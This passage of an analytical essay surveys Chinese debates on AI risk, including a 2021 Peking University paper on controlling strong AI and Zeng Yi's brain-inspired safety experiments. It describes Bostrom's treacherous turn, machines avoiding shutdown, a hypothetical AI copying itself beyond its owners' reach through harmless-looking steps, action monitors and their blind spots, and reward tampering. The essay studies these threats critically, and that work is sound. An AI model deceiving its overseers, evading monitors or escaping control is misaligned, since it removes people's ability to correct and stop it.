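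Lin replied that American and British scientists would carry on even if China stopped, and China would then fall behind and be beaten, as it had been a hundred years earlier. Jiang conceded the point. He compared AI to the atomic bomb, which Einstein had urged Roosevelt to develop for fear that Germany would get it first. Einstein later signed a declaration against nuclear weapons at the end of his life. In a new book, Jiang had divided science and technology into four types, and he placed AI in the type covering controversial work that people now have no choice but to do. He said China should develop military AI in the same spirit in which it had built its own nuclear bombs and satellite.

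This left little of Jiang's demand to stop dangerous technologies at the source. It's also an odd lesson to draw from Einstein, because the German bomb project turned out to be far behind, and the American race against it still produced the weapon. Jiang could have used the story to ask how anyone knew what other countries would do if China held back.

He did better when he questioned Wei about risks engineers already knew about. Wei described self-driving cars whose cameras had trouble recognising traffic lights. Designers had thought of giving every junction an internet address so the car could look up whether the light was red. A hacker could then change the signal and cause a crash, but a designer would still want to try the idea because it was new. Wei said that while a risk was small or still under control, researchers thought more about the technical challenge and whether the thing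 could be done.

Jiang compared this to raising a tiger while telling oneself that it is still small and a long way from eating anyone. He thought it more reasonable to consider the danger before deciding whether to keep a tiger. The comparison works as advice about timing, even though nobody in 2017 knew what AI would grow into, as everyone does with a tiger cub. A technology is easiest to refuse before companies and customers depend on it, which is usually also when its dangers are hardest to demonstrate.

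Wei suggested that AI research might need to brake once it began to simulate human consciousness, and pointed out that laws already restricted cloning. Lin disagreed at once because he expected conscious robots to become a major field in which every country would invest heavily. Wei also told the audience that consciousness was one of four basic questions science had not solved, which weakened his own proposal because researchers might not know when they had reached the limit.

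A journalist asked Lin why he expected science to do more good than harm. Lin answered that humanity had so far survived its weapons of mass destruction, and that past extinctions had been caused by the environment, not by the species itself. The first reason offers little reassurance, because only a species that has survived can look back on its record. The second doesn't rule out extinction by a superintelligence, which would be part of our environment just as the people who wiped out the dodo were part of the dodo's.

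### Could people keep up, or join the machines?

An employee of a space company asked whether people and machines could evolve together instead of fighting. Jiang thought this would only be a gentler way of exterminating people. He said that our sense of who we are depends on memory, and that memory implants were the first thing advocates of merging discussed. Someone with implanted memories might no longer know who he was, and others might control what he thought.

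Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, was more hopeful. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence"), Han (2019) granted that a superintelligence might dominate, enslave or even destroy people. But he thought popular opinion was inconsistent, because people denied that human nature had to change and then despaired when machines improved. He argued that people also increase their own intellectual powers when they invent and upgrade AI, and that they would now have to promote their own evolution deliberately.

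This answers the pessimists only if people improve fast enough. Liu Liyuan's article had already reported Hawking's fear that an AI could redesign itself ever faster while slow biological evolution held people back. Han could reply that people no longer relied on biology alone. But the faster people improved by adding machines to their brains, the more Jiang's question about who was thinking would apply to them.

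Cheng Guangyun took this further in *From A Man-Machine Relationship to Inter Human Relations* (Cheng, 2019), printed directly after Zhao's article in January 2019. He wanted to define humans by what they do (functionalism) instead of by their inner nature (essentialism). An intelligent machine that people use as a tool would remain a machine, but an "uncontrolled" robot, acting as a subject, could count as a new kind of human. People's relations with it would then be relations among humans. Cheng did not think it self-evident that natural humans should stand above everyone else. He saw three ways for natural humans to avoid elimination: evolving further, living in parallel with the robots, or merging with them.

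If Cheng is right, Zhao's bomb looks like a death sentence for a person who tries to improve himself. That is a serious moral objection to the bomb, but only if doing what humans do is enough to make something human. Even then, the robots would be no less dangerous, since humans have enslaved and massacred other humans throughout history, usually when one side was much stronger. Cheng's second option, living in parallel, would also require enough energy and land for both humans and robots, so it depends on something like Zhao's first condition.

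### Marxists on who owns the machines

Yuan Wei, who taught Marxism at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, quoted Zhao's sentence about the end of humanity to dispute it. He thought such fears rested on a hidden assumption that AI is a kind of human being, only more capable. He argued that it isn't, because it cannot engage in practice (实践), the conscious activity through which people change the world and are changed by it. Marx had written that even the worst architect differs from the best bee because he builds the house in his head first. Yuan found no such purpose, creativity or self-awareness in AI. In his view, it only carries out instructions, even when engineers say it "learns", and he called it "machine 2.0".

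Yuan's example was AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol without knowing that it was playing Go. Yuan took this as proof that the program could not be human. But if a machine can win at Go this way, it may be able to beat people at other things too. Nothing in Yuan's argument rules this out for running an economy or fighting a war. Zhao might have accepted much of what Yuan said about existing machines, since Zhao was worried about machines that could reflect on themselves.

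The other half of Yuan's case is that AI's effects depend on the mode of production, above all on who owns the machines and what they are used for. Under capitalism, he argued, AI would put workers out of their jobs and widen the gap between rich and poor. A small elite might use it with genetic engineering to make themselves superhuman. Capitalist states would go on competing, and if they combined AI with nuclear weapons, humanity might destroy itself. Under socialism, the same machines would give everyone more free time. Yuan accepted that some risks would remain, such as crime, but thought they would be controllable and would not threaten human survival.

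Liu Haijun, a professor of Marxism at Tianjin Normal University, drew a similar conclusion from *Capital* and its manuscripts in 2021. He described three paradoxes. AI saves labour, but under private ownership the workers it frees become unemployed and then useless. It creates wealth, but wages stay low and inequality grows. It increases people's power over the world, but because owners use it to compete for profit, people end up enslaved by things. Liu's solution was public ownership. Unlike Zhao, both men thought Marx's analysis of nineteenth-century machinery already covered AI.

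Ownership matters for jobs and wages. It also affects safety, because a company racing for profit may cut corners. But the Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986 belonged to a socialist state, and its operators were not trying to make a profit. Changing who owns a complicated machine does not help engineers understand how it will behave. If an AI has a goal its makers didn't intend, public ownership would not change that goal.

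Yuan also claimed more for China than his argument supports. He wrote that socialism had removed the major risks at the root, and that China should seize the opportunity to develop AI. But one of his examples of useful AI was a speech recogniser from Baidu, a private company with shareholders in New York. And by his own account, the threat of war lasts as long as capitalist states do, so China would face it whatever its own system.

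Other writers who blamed people for the danger were less interested in Marx. A 2016 essay on the People's Tribune website, *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How 'strong AI' will change the world"), argues that existing machines could get out of control only as aircraft, dams or nuclear power stations can. It says the real issue is how to prevent a few people from using technology to damage everyone else's freedom and dignity more conveniently and less visibly. Public ownership would not solve this, it argues, since officials can control a technology as tightly as capitalists can.

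### What Confucians and Daoists made of it

The largest attempt to apply Chinese traditions to AI came from the Berggruen Institute, an American research organisation with a centre at Peking University. From late 2017 it brought philosophers and AI scientists together, and at one workshop the philosophers questioned the scientists about the AI revolution. The discussions led to a Chinese book with 17 contributors, *Intelligence and Wisdom*, which the institute's announcement dates to March 2020. In it, Zhao described unlimited technological progress as a dangerous gamble. The ethicist He Huaihong proposed thinking about AI as if we were back in the Axial Age, the centuries around 500 BC in which Confucius, the Buddha and the early Greek philosophers lived.

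Song Bing (2021), the editor of *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the English edition, suggests that Chinese thinkers were calmer than Western ones because Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not place humanity at the top of the universe. People have always lived with other forms of existence, so in Song's view living with more capable machines need not end badly. All three schools also teach self-restraint and reflection, and Song sees the risks of new technology as a chance for humanity to reconsider its values.

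Song says in the same passage that many Chinese philosophers did not believe machines would become more intelligent than people, which is a simpler explanation for their calm than Daoism. Not all of her contributors were calm. She found the Confucians the most alarmed, because robots that provide affection or care for the elderly threaten the family ties on which Confucian ethics rests. They were defending the family as something specifically human, rather than the survival of the species.

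In "The Artificial Intelligence Challenge and the End of Humanity", a chapter in Song's volume, Li Chenyang argues that people will lose their claim to be unique, since machines can match any ability they single out as special. The "end" in the title refers to this loss, not to extinction. It also means purpose, and Li wants AI to serve human purposes. He expects people to merge with machines to some extent and thinks they should celebrate this, because the fixed human nature they fear losing never existed.

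Li supports this with a story from the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi*. A gardener waters his plants by carrying water from a well in a jar. A disciple of Confucius tells him about a machine that could irrigate a hundred plots a day, and the gardener replies that he knows of such machines but would be ashamed to use one. He says that ingenious machines produce ingenious minds, and that people with ingenious minds lose their simplicity. This is one of the oldest Chinese arguments against using a machine. Li rejects it, arguing that simplicity was never essential to being human.

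Li draws on two Confucians, Mencius and Xunzi, for ways to make machines behave well. Mencius taught that people are born with a heart that cannot bear to see others suffer, as when someone sees a child about to fall into a well. Li would give machines an equivalent, a principle against causing hurt that overrides everything else. Xunzi thought that people become good by learning society's rules, so machines could learn rules too. Li wants to combine the two approaches by making human benefit the machine's main purpose and having the rules serve it. In Confucian ethics, people can also care for family, strangers and things to different degrees, so a machine could have some moral standing without having the same standing as a person.

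This gives a rich account of how people might live with moderately capable robots, but it is of little help with a superintelligence. Giving a machine Mencius's heart is a form of value loading, and Li has no method for doing it. Xunzi's rules work among people partly because nobody is stronger than everyone else combined, so a ruler or a neighbour can punish someone who breaks them. People could not count on being able to punish a superintelligence.

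Li's reading of these philosophers also counts against Song's explanation. Both stressed what sets people apart from animals, and Xunzi called humans the most precious beings under heaven. Confucianism may be less centred on humans than some Western traditions, but it offers little basis for indifference to humans being replaced. The case for coexistence also doesn't depend on these traditions. After ChatGPT appeared, Wang and Ma's *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society* used evolutionary theory and game theory to argue for a harmonious society of humans and AI.

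### Home-grown and borrowed arguments

*Tianxia* is the clearest case of a Chinese idea that added something to the debate, since it made world politics a condition of safety. Li's use of Mencius and Xunzi and Yu's appeal to the *Book of Changes* also added something, although Yu's conclusion that humanity ought to survive could be reached without it. Zhao's fear of a machine that rewrites itself was familiar from Bostrom and Kurzweil, but his warning against teaching machines human values came from neither. He published a Chinese book on AI in 2022, and Zhou Xuejian began a review of it, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, by mentioning a vague view that Chinese philosophy might struggle with such questions. The English edition, *The Future of Bi-Subjectivities When AI Speaks Its Mind* (Zhao 2027), includes the 2018 essay among six chapters from before ChatGPT.

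Jiang drew mostly on fiction. He and Mu Yunqiu had just translated a selection of science-fiction stories from the journal *Nature*, about ten of which involved AI, most of them with absurd endings and an undertone of worry. He believed that Western scientists and science-fiction writers had an unwritten agreement that the writers would imagine what might go wrong with the scientists' work. He took on the same role in Chinese newspapers, which helps explain why he described scenes vividly but often left out how they would come about.

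Yu and Li both described AI as the latest in a series of scientific developments that humbled humanity. Freud made this account famous in 1917, listing Copernicus, Darwin and psychoanalysis in that order. Li kept Darwin and added Nietzsche, while Yu, in Shanghai, replaced Darwin with Marx.

The Marxists borrowed from other writers. Yuan and Liu Haijun both used Harari's phrase "useless class" for people without work. For the philosophy of mind, Yuan cited a 2013 book on Wittgenstein and AI by the philosopher Xu Yingjin. He took Hawking's warning from a Chinese text of Hawking's 2017 Beijing speech, including the mistranslation "all-round development". He explained the warning as a fear of war between capitalist states armed with intelligent weapons, rather than a fear of losing control of the machines.

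## The 2021 Peking University paper on the risks of strong AI

Three years after his exchange with Zhou, Huang and six Peking University colleagues wrote *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on how to keep strong AI under control. The Chinese Academy of Engineering's journal received it on 7 April 2021 and put it online on 1 June. The group still hoped to build strong AI on brain-like machines, and described it as something people want and are already creating. They presented Zhou's advice to leave strong AI alone alongside Huang's reply, and concluded that researchers needed safeguards and a code of conduct.

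### The authors and their project

The seven authors were Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai, Duan Peiqi, Shi Boxin, Yu Zhaofei, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen. Yu had written the review of brain-like machines with Huang. Gao, a member of the Academy, was the most influential. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, he led a study session on AI in 2018 for the Politburo, the small group at the top of the Communist Party. The session shows that Gao had access to China's leaders, but since it came more than two years before the paper, it isn't evidence that he warned them about strong AI. The paper doesn't record who wrote which part. Senior scientists often put their names last, as Huang and Gao did here, so the younger authors may have done most of the writing.

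The paper was funded by an Academy advisory project titled "Research on a development strategy for the security and independent control of new-generation AI". Such projects give the government strategic advice, so the paper is closer to a policy briefing than a laboratory report. "Independent control" (自主可控) usually means that China can make and run a technology without relying on foreign suppliers. But a machine built entirely from Chinese chips and software could still escape its makers' control. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, finds a similar ambiguity in the leadership's old phrase about "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI, which he thinks referred mainly to national security and sovereign control.

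### Three sources of danger

Liu and colleagues begin with models that nobody can interpret. Opacity does no harm by itself, but it makes every other fault harder to find. They imagine a brain-like machine that diagnoses patients. Doctors could estimate its reliability from its record, but they couldn't fully trust it because they wouldn't know which facts about a patient had led to a diagnosis. Nobody would know whether some pattern of noise among the machine's electrical pulses might change its answer, either. Liu and colleagues also mention image generators that learn to leave out whatever is too hard to draw. If strong AI developed similar gaps in training, someone might exploit them.

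The next source of risk is unreliable algorithms and hardware. A European rocket launch failed because a high-precision number had more digits than the hardware could hold. On Wall Street, a false assumption in automated trading caused the "flash crash", which the group says cost more than a trillion dollars. (Prices mostly recovered the same day, so most of this was a temporary drop in market value.) The group also expects hackers to attack strong AI once it is widely used.

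This part probably draws on Tegmark, who tells the same rocket story in *Life 3.0* and distinguishes between building a system correctly, checking that its assumptions hold, and protecting it from attack. The Peking University paper covers the same problems in the same order, although it cites Chinese articles for the accidents.

The last source of risk is "uncontrollable autonomous consciousness". The group writes that people can control the first version of a strong AI well, but that the machine could then design its own rules of evolution, perhaps far more efficiently than people can. The result would be an intelligence explosion, which does not require consciousness. The group thinks consciousness would let machines exchange information and so learn faster, but ordinary computers on a network already do that. Consciousness would also create a legal problem, because a court would have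 to decide whether a conscious machine was a legal subject or someone's property.

### Capability, motive and behaviour

Liu and colleagues propose assessing the danger by looking at an AI's capability, motives and behaviour. They call this an assessment system, but it has no scales, thresholds or tests.

To describe AI capability, the paper borrows an image from Tegmark, who took it from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Human abilities form a landscape in which the height of each place shows how hard that task is for a computer. A rising sea covers the tasks computers can already do. The critical point comes when the water reaches the design of AI itself and machines take over that work from people. This gives assessors a definite event to watch for, though the paper doesn't explain how to measure the water level.

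The part on motives opens with questions about people's choices. Liu and colleagues ask how to build a robust AGI, how to control AI weapons without an arms race, and how to stop the gains from AI from making society more unequal. These questions are very similar to ones Tegmark asks about the near future. Liu and colleagues then ask whether a machine might stop obeying.

The discussion of behaviour is short but better. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one person acts for another but may have different interests, as a manager may differ from a company's owner. Bostrom applied the idea to people and a superintelligence, and Liu and colleagues follow him. They point out that a strong AI can work out its own strategies, so its behaviour in early tests doesn't show whether it will be reliable later. "Behaviourist methods" may therefore fail. This is an important point for officials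 to understand about safety tests. It also weakens the group's own scheme, which lists behaviour among the things to assess but offers no other way to find out a machine's motives.

### A treacherous turn that depends on consciousness

Liu and colleagues cite Bostrom for the treacherous turn but change the concept. They write that AI is no cause for worry while it is weak and people can control it, but that once it surpasses people in every respect and has consciousness as people do, it is hard to judge whether it will keep obeying. They call this situation the treacherous turn. Later they treat it as a stage of development at which AI far exceeds people in every field and counts as superintelligence.

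In Bostrom's argument, a machine can turn against humans without being conscious. He explains why it would by instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals would give a machine the same reasons to gain resources and avoid being shut down. Liu and colleagues leave this out. Greater ability alone doesn't explain why a machine would disobey, so they may have included consciousness to explain it.

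The change matters in practice because an inspector who relied on this version would look for signs of consciousness, which nobody knows how to detect reliably, and might approve a machine that could plan a takeover without being conscious. It could also persuade engineers that they are safe as long as they don't build a conscious machine. The reassurance about weak AI is hard to reconcile with the group's own examples, since the software behind the rocket failure and the flash crash was not intelligent at all.

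### Safeguards during research

The group's first recommendation for researchers is to make models easier to understand, using brain science, mathematics and meta-learning, which trains a system to learn new tasks from its experience of earlier ones. Liu and colleagues think meta-learning could make models more interpretable because it imitates human learning. Logogram replies that researchers are very far from interpreting any significant mechanism in a deep learning system, and that a mechanism for learning in general might be more abstract and even harder to interpret.

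Liu and colleagues also want to explore how meta-learning could let AGI "produce autonomous consciousness" as people do. Taken literally, this safeguard would create the danger they had just warned about. Logogram suggests a more charitable reading, in which "consciousness" means the mental structure that lets people learn from few examples. Elsewhere in the paper, the word seems closer in meaning to a machine's awareness of its own situation and its ability to scheme. Liu and colleagues don't define it, so the intended meaning is unclear.

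The proposal for explicit rules is more concrete. One network would hold the machine's values and guide a second network that chooses its actions. Liu and colleagues admit that the value network's reasoning would be hard to constrain, because its algorithm is complex and nobody can fully control its training data. They would therefore attach written rules to the action network and check each action against them.

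Such rules could stop a robot from pushing someone downstairs, but they would work less well against a harmful plan made of permitted steps. For example, a machine could put a copy of itself beyond its owners' reach by renting a computer, copying a file and sending an email, in that order, even though each action is harmless on its own.

The group proposes a monitor that looks at sequences of actions over time and interrupts the machine when they depart from acceptable values. It would use trusted computing, which defends computers against malicious code and which the group compares to an immune system. Trusted computing usually checks that a computer is running the software its owner approved, but a strong AI with a bad goal might be running exactly that software. To catch it, the monitor would have to recognise bad intentions from behaviour, which Liu and colleagues have already explained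 is difficult. Even so, a monitor that can interrupt an action is more useful than a test done only before the machine goes into service, and it could catch many ordinary faults.

Liu and colleagues also want standards for model design, training methods, datasets and safety. They discuss the first two mostly in terms of convenience. Standard building blocks make it easier to move a model between systems and let chip designers speed up common calculations. These are good reasons for standards, but such standards would help people build strong AI sooner whether or not anyone could control it. The group calls safety standards the strongest guarantee against the risks but doesn't propose one that an engineer could apply.

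### Choosing a machine's motives

The group first discusses harm caused by people during the period when strong AI is in use. It covers the detection of DeepFakes (convincing fake videos made with AI), malicious software components from outside suppliers, and an airliner whose faulty automatic controls the pilots could not override. It then discusses superintelligence and borrows from Bostrom four ways of selecting a machine's motives.

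| Method | Chinese term in the paper | Idea | Difficulty the group raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct specification | 直接规定 | People state rules, or a result to achieve | Rules leave key words undefined, and a machine can reach a result in unwanted ways |
| Domesticity | 驯化 | The machine's own goal is to keep its activities within limits | None |
| Augmentation | 扩增 | People start with a well-motivated agent and increase its abilities | The motives may change or break as ability grows |
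| Indirect normativity | 间接规范 | People specify a procedure by which the machine works out its standards | None |

The examples are Bostrom's too. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being, but it leaves "harm" and "human" undefined, gives no way to weigh one harm against another, and gives no reason for excluding digital minds and other animals with feelings. The group thinks it unlikely that anyone could now write detailed rules for every situation and get them right the first time. Specifying a result instead of rules can also fail, because a machine told to keep people smiling could stimulate their facial muscles rather than make them happy. This example resembles Yudkowsky's galaxy of smiling faces.

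Liu and colleagues don't choose among the four methods but turn to value loading, since people can't foresee every situation or constantly watch a machine's motives. A complete table of situations and correct responses would be infinitely long, so values have to take a more abstract form, such as a formula or a rule. They describe evolutionary algorithms as a possible route, in which a computer would generate rules at random, score them and keep the best. Reinforcement learning might also let a machine accumulate values while it learns to solve problems.

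Bostrom had considered both methods and thought them unpromising. An evolutionary search finds whatever scores well, which may differ from what its designers wanted. A machine that learns by maximising a reward may take control of the reward itself as the surest way to get it. Scoring values also requires someone to define good values first. He saw more promise in having the machine discover human values from evidence, an approach the Peking University group leaves out.

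In the next paragraph, the group largely withdraws its suggestion. It writes that human values come from a long evolution that would be very hard to reproduce, and that the mechanism suits only the human brain, so it could work only in a machine that simulates a whole brain. This leads back to Huang's research with microscopes and supercomputers. Logogram says the passage reads like "a ramble of some related thoughts" rather than a serious research proposal. This judgment is harsh but hard to dispute, because no engineer could tell from the passage what to try first.

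### The paper as research

The paper reports no experiment and contains no mathematics, which is a minor fault in a briefing. It also doesn't rank the problems, and officials would have needed to know which to tackle first. It recommends international cooperation and training more specialists, including entrepreneurs who can promote AI products. Its example of cooperation is a declaration on AI that 25 European countries signed in 2018. It names no agency that should act and gives no budget or deadline. Its conclusion adds that, to protect privacy, AGI should serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative, which conflicts with the earlier advice to develop machines that learn to learn.

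Because the paper covers DeepFakes and a rocket accident as well as superintelligence, an official who would have dismissed superintelligence as science fiction might still read about fraud and accidents. But the problems need different solutions. Engineers could correct the error in the rocket's software once they found it, whereas a superintelligence might have a reason to stop engineers from correcting its errors.

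Liu and colleagues had better technical material available in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which describes faults that researchers could study in existing systems, such as harmful side effects and programs that earn their reward without doing the intended task. They could have used it to connect the accidents of the time to the dangers of strong AI, but they give it only half a sentence. They also attribute it to an OpenAI team, though most of the people who wrote it worked at Google or at universities.

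Liu and colleagues also claim that China was behind the international frontier on AGI safety, and that Chinese academics and companies concentrated on development and rarely considered the need for safety. They offer no survey or count to support this. The historian Wang Yanyu had come to a similar view ten months earlier, when he called AI risk a field of research in urgent need of development. Agreement between a historian and seven computer scientists makes the claim a little more credible, but it doesn't replace a count. Liu and colleagues cite neither Wang nor Zhao's essay on superintelligence, so some of the neglect they saw may have been researchers overlooking work in other disciplines.

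### A borrowed warning and its later use

The most quoted sentence is in the conclusion: if AI reaches a certain level and an intelligence explosion follows, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". "Default" must mean what happens if people do nothing, because the paper goes on to urge them to prevent the catastrophe. It calls for a controlled intelligence explosion, with starting conditions that lead to a desired result or at least keep the outcome within acceptable limits.

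These sentences closely follow the opening of Bostrom's chapter on the control problem. In the preceding chapter, titled "Is the default outcome doom?", Bostrom argues for his answer. The Peking University group states that answer but leaves out most of the argument. The group cites his book several times earlier in the paper, but the conclusion has no references, so a reader who doesn't know the book could easily mistake the warning for the group's own finding.

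The journal's website shows 23,817 visits to the paper and no citations. Some visitors may not have read the paper, and the citation count is certainly incomplete, because *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) cites it. That reference list gives Liu's first name as a surname and drops the word "General" from the title, which might have caused an automatic counter to miss the citation. Still, nothing suggests that the paper started a line of research in China.

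Analysts writing in English have found the paper more useful, chiefly as evidence of Chinese opinion. Wasil and Durgin quote its sentence about the intelligence explosion and attribute it to scientists in Peking University's computer science department. They explain that they looked for statements acknowledging extreme risks and that their search was not systematic, so the quotation shows that some Chinese scientists were willing to publish such a warning, but not how many agreed. Wasil and Durgin don't mention that the source was Bostrom's book, published in Oxford, or that the Peking University group complained that few people in China were paying attention. A reader could wrongly conclude that Chinese and American experts had reached the same view independently.

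Sheehan, more cautiously, calls the arguments "not especially novel" and values the paper as an early sign of concern because of Gao's standing. He described Gao as the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI. That stopped being true in April 2025, when Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI, according to the *Special Edition* from Concordia AI, which follows AI safety in China. Gao's influence is a good reason to notice the paper, but his name on it doesn't show how worried he was. Sheehan reports that at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Gao called AGI a distant possibility. Concordia AI reports that he also spoke there about a broad range of AGI safety risks, including technical problems, dangers from the advance of the technology, and ethical concerns. He was evidently still interested in the subject but did not treat it as urgent.

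By 2026, people looking for signs of Chinese concern had stronger evidence. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky helped to found, quotes Xi Jinping on measures to prevent a loss of control, along with several other officials and scientists. It doesn't cite the 2021 paper.

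## Brain-inspired and ethics-oriented safety research around Zeng Yi

The Peking University paper reported no experiments, but Zeng Yi's group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, also in Beijing, had been running experiments in brain-inspired AI since at least 2016. While Huang wanted to copy a whole brain, Zeng's group models one mental ability at a time, such as recognising oneself or feeling for others. For each ability, it builds a small network with a part for each brain area that neuroscientists think is involved.

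The group believes that a machine with a model of itself and of others can come to act morally, while one that only follows rules cannot. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) stated this view most fully in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, well after the first experiments. They rely on an account of how morality evolved, in which mammals first cared for their young and later extended that care to mates, relatives and groups. A machine would follow a similar path, starting by learning about its own body, its abilities and the effects of its actions. Then it could tell itself apart from others, work out what they believe and want ("theory of mind"), and share what they feel ("affective empathy"). Zeng and his co-authors expect moral intuition to develop from this, followed by moral reasoning.

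They contrast this with the usual way of training language models, in which people rate the answers and the model learns to produce answers that people like. They criticize that method using the ideas of Wang Yangming, a Confucian philosopher of the Ming dynasty. In their account, an AI contains neither good nor evil before training, training on human data puts both in, and human ratings are supposed to teach it to know good from evil. But they argue that knowing requires understanding, understanding requires thinking, and only something with a sense of self can think. They cite Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" for the last step, which it doesn't support very well, because Descartes argued that whatever thinks must exist, and a thing can exist without a sense of self.

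### How the networks learn

The group mostly uses spiking neural networks, built from the same leaky, pulsing neurons as Huang's brain-like machines. Neurons in an ordinary artificial network pass plain numbers to each other instead. Spiking networks can learn from the timing of the pulses, by a rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which describes the effect that Bi and Poo found. If Δt is the time at which the sending neuron fires minus the time at which the receiving neuron fires, the strength of the connection changes by

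Δw = A₊ · exp(Δt/τ₊) when Δt < 0

Δw = −A₋ · exp(−Δt/τ₋) when Δt > 0

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *A Brain-Inspired Theory of Mind Spiking Neural Network for Reducing Safety Risks*, set the strengthening factor A₊ to 0.925, the weakening factor A₋ to 0.1 and both time constants to 20 milliseconds. With these values, a connection strengthens by 0.72 if the sending neuron fires 5 milliseconds before the receiver, but by only 0.13 if it fires 40 milliseconds before. If the sending neuron fires 5 milliseconds after the receiver, the connection weakens by 0.08. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the connection also keeps a fading trace of this timing, and a reward signal standing in for dopamine determines whether the trace strengthens or weakens the connection.

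Zhao and colleagues say that such a model is easier to interpret than an ordinary deep network. That advantage comes mainly from dividing the network into parts with known functions, which engineers could also do in a network without spiking neurons.

### Three robots at a mirror

*Robot in the mirror* (2020) describes the classic mirror test, in which an experimenter secretly marks the face of an infant or an animal and watches how it reacts to its reflection. A subject that touches the mark passes. Chimpanzees, dolphins, elephants and magpies have all passed.

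*Toward Robot Self-Consciousness (II)* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) describes a test in which three identical, unmarked robots stood in front of a mirror and moved their arms at random at the same time. Each robot had to work out which reflection was its own.

During training, a robot moved an arm to some angle and saw several arms moving in the mirror. STDP strengthened the links between the angle it had chosen and the angles it saw. Because the other robots' angles kept changing, the link to its own angle gradually became the strongest. In one example, a robot repeated a movement at 88 degrees while the other two made 100 random movements each, and its strongest link ended up at 88 degrees. In the test, the robot predicted what it should see and picked the reflection that matched. Its measurements varied by 3.69 degrees on average, so the group allowed a difference of 4 degrees. All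 three robots passed all nine runs of the test.

Twenty-seven correct answers out of 27 can't be luck, but the task is easy for a machine. If the arm angles were spread evenly around a circle, another robot would come within 4 degrees of the prediction only about once in 45 movements, and each cycle had 20 points to compare. The robots also had help from an ordinary image classifier, which the group had trained for about 16 hours on 1,000 pictures each of the robot's left arm, its right arm, its own head and other heads. In 2022 the group included the test in *BrainCog*, its software platform for spiking networks. The instructions for BrainCog's *Mirror Test* set the permitted difference to zero, because simulated arms make no errors.

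A robot that passes has learned which movements it is causing, which is useful for any machine with a body. The title of the 2018 paper suggests that this is self-consciousness, which is much more doubtful. *Robot self/other distinction* (2020), another robotics paper, quotes an earlier criticism that simulating some features of self-recognition doesn't show that the underlying mechanism is the same, or even remotely related. The experiment also didn't test moral behaviour, since the robots had no opportunity to help or harm one another.

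### A bystander that prevents collisions

The 2022 experiment on theory of mind was the group's most direct work on safety before ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues adapted a standard psychological test, in which a person has to realise that someone else doesn't know what they themselves know. Their version used a seven-by-seven grid with walls and three agents, two pedestrians and a bystander, each trying to reach its own goal. The walls blocked the agents' views, so a pedestrian could walk into another agent it hadn't seen.

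The pedestrian of interest followed one of three policies. A reckless pedestrian had learned only to get closer to its goal. An experienced one had also learned to avoid collisions with anyone it could see. A cautious one did both and also kept away from walls, because somebody might be behind them.

The bystander's network had four parts. One suppressed the bystander's own view in order to estimate what the pedestrian could see. Another judged from the pedestrian's recent moves which policy it was following. The remaining two predicted its next move and whether that move was safe. If it wasn't, the bystander stopped the pedestrian. After 300 training episodes, the group ran 100 random layouts for each policy and gave every agent a score:

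P = max(50 − 3t − 40c − 10h, 0)

Here *t* is the time the agent took to reach its goal, *c* is 1 if it collided with another agent, and *h* is 1 if it helped one.

With the network, the bystander helped when help was needed. Reckless and experienced pedestrians had clearly fewer collisions. Cautious ones had few to begin with, and the bystander mostly left them alone. Its average score was 35.93 with a reckless pedestrian, 37.28 with an experienced one and 37.76 with a cautious one. It lost ten points each time it helped, so the gap between the reckless and cautious cases would amount to about 18 extra interventions in 100 runs, if nothing else differed.

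But the agent never learned to help. The programmers gave it a fixed rule to stop anyone whose next move looked unsafe, and the network's predictions only determined when the rule applied. With the opposite rule, the same predictions would have helped it cause collisions. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can help more effectively if it understands what others believe. It doesn't support the group's larger claim that such understanding can lead a machine to act morally, because the moral behavior came from a fixed rule, the kind the group considers inadequate.

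The researchers knew the Western literature on AI safety. They list the problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Huang's group had mentioned in half a sentence, and explain that their approach differs because it gives the unsafe agent a helper instead of improving the agent itself. This could work for self-driving cars or service robots, but it is less promising for a superintelligence, because the helper would have to predict something much more intelligent than itself.

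### An agent that shares another's pain

In July 2022 the group published *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task* (Feng, Zeng and Lu, 2022). The idea came from an experiment in which rats learned to open a container and free a trapped companion. The group wanted an agent to rescue another because it shared the other's pain, without anyone writing a rule to help.

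They first defined pain as a mismatch between where an agent in a grid world predicts its next move will take it and where it ends up. If the agent hits a dangerous object, its steering fails, so a command to go right sends it left. The model adds up the squared differences between the predicted and actual positions of the agent's five corners, and any total above zero counts equally as pain. In the recorded run, the agent collided at step 19 and remained in that state until it reached safety at step 82.

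The network that produces this shared pain has 130 neurons: 40 for emotion, 50 for movement and 40 for perception. An agent turns red when it is in pain itself, but not when it shares another agent's pain. The colour stands in for a cry or a grimace, and the agent perceives it after a delay of 200 milliseconds. The movement neurons are still firing then, so STDP strengthens the connections to them from the neurons that perceive red. After 100 rounds of training, the sight of another red agent activates the same movement neurons, which then activate the neurons for pain. The group calls them mirror neurons, after cells in monkeys and people that respond both to doing something and to seeing it done. Other neurons fire only when the agent itself is in pain, which lets it tell its own pain from another's.

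In the rescue experiment, Feng and colleagues put a trained agent in a safe area, with a switch that opened a way out for a second agent in a dangerous area. When the second agent got hurt and turned red, the first agent's pain neurons fired, and the first agent moved around until it happened to touch the switch. The second agent then escaped and turned green, and the first agent's pain stopped. The model treated this relief as a reward, so the first agent learned to go to the switch as quickly as possible.

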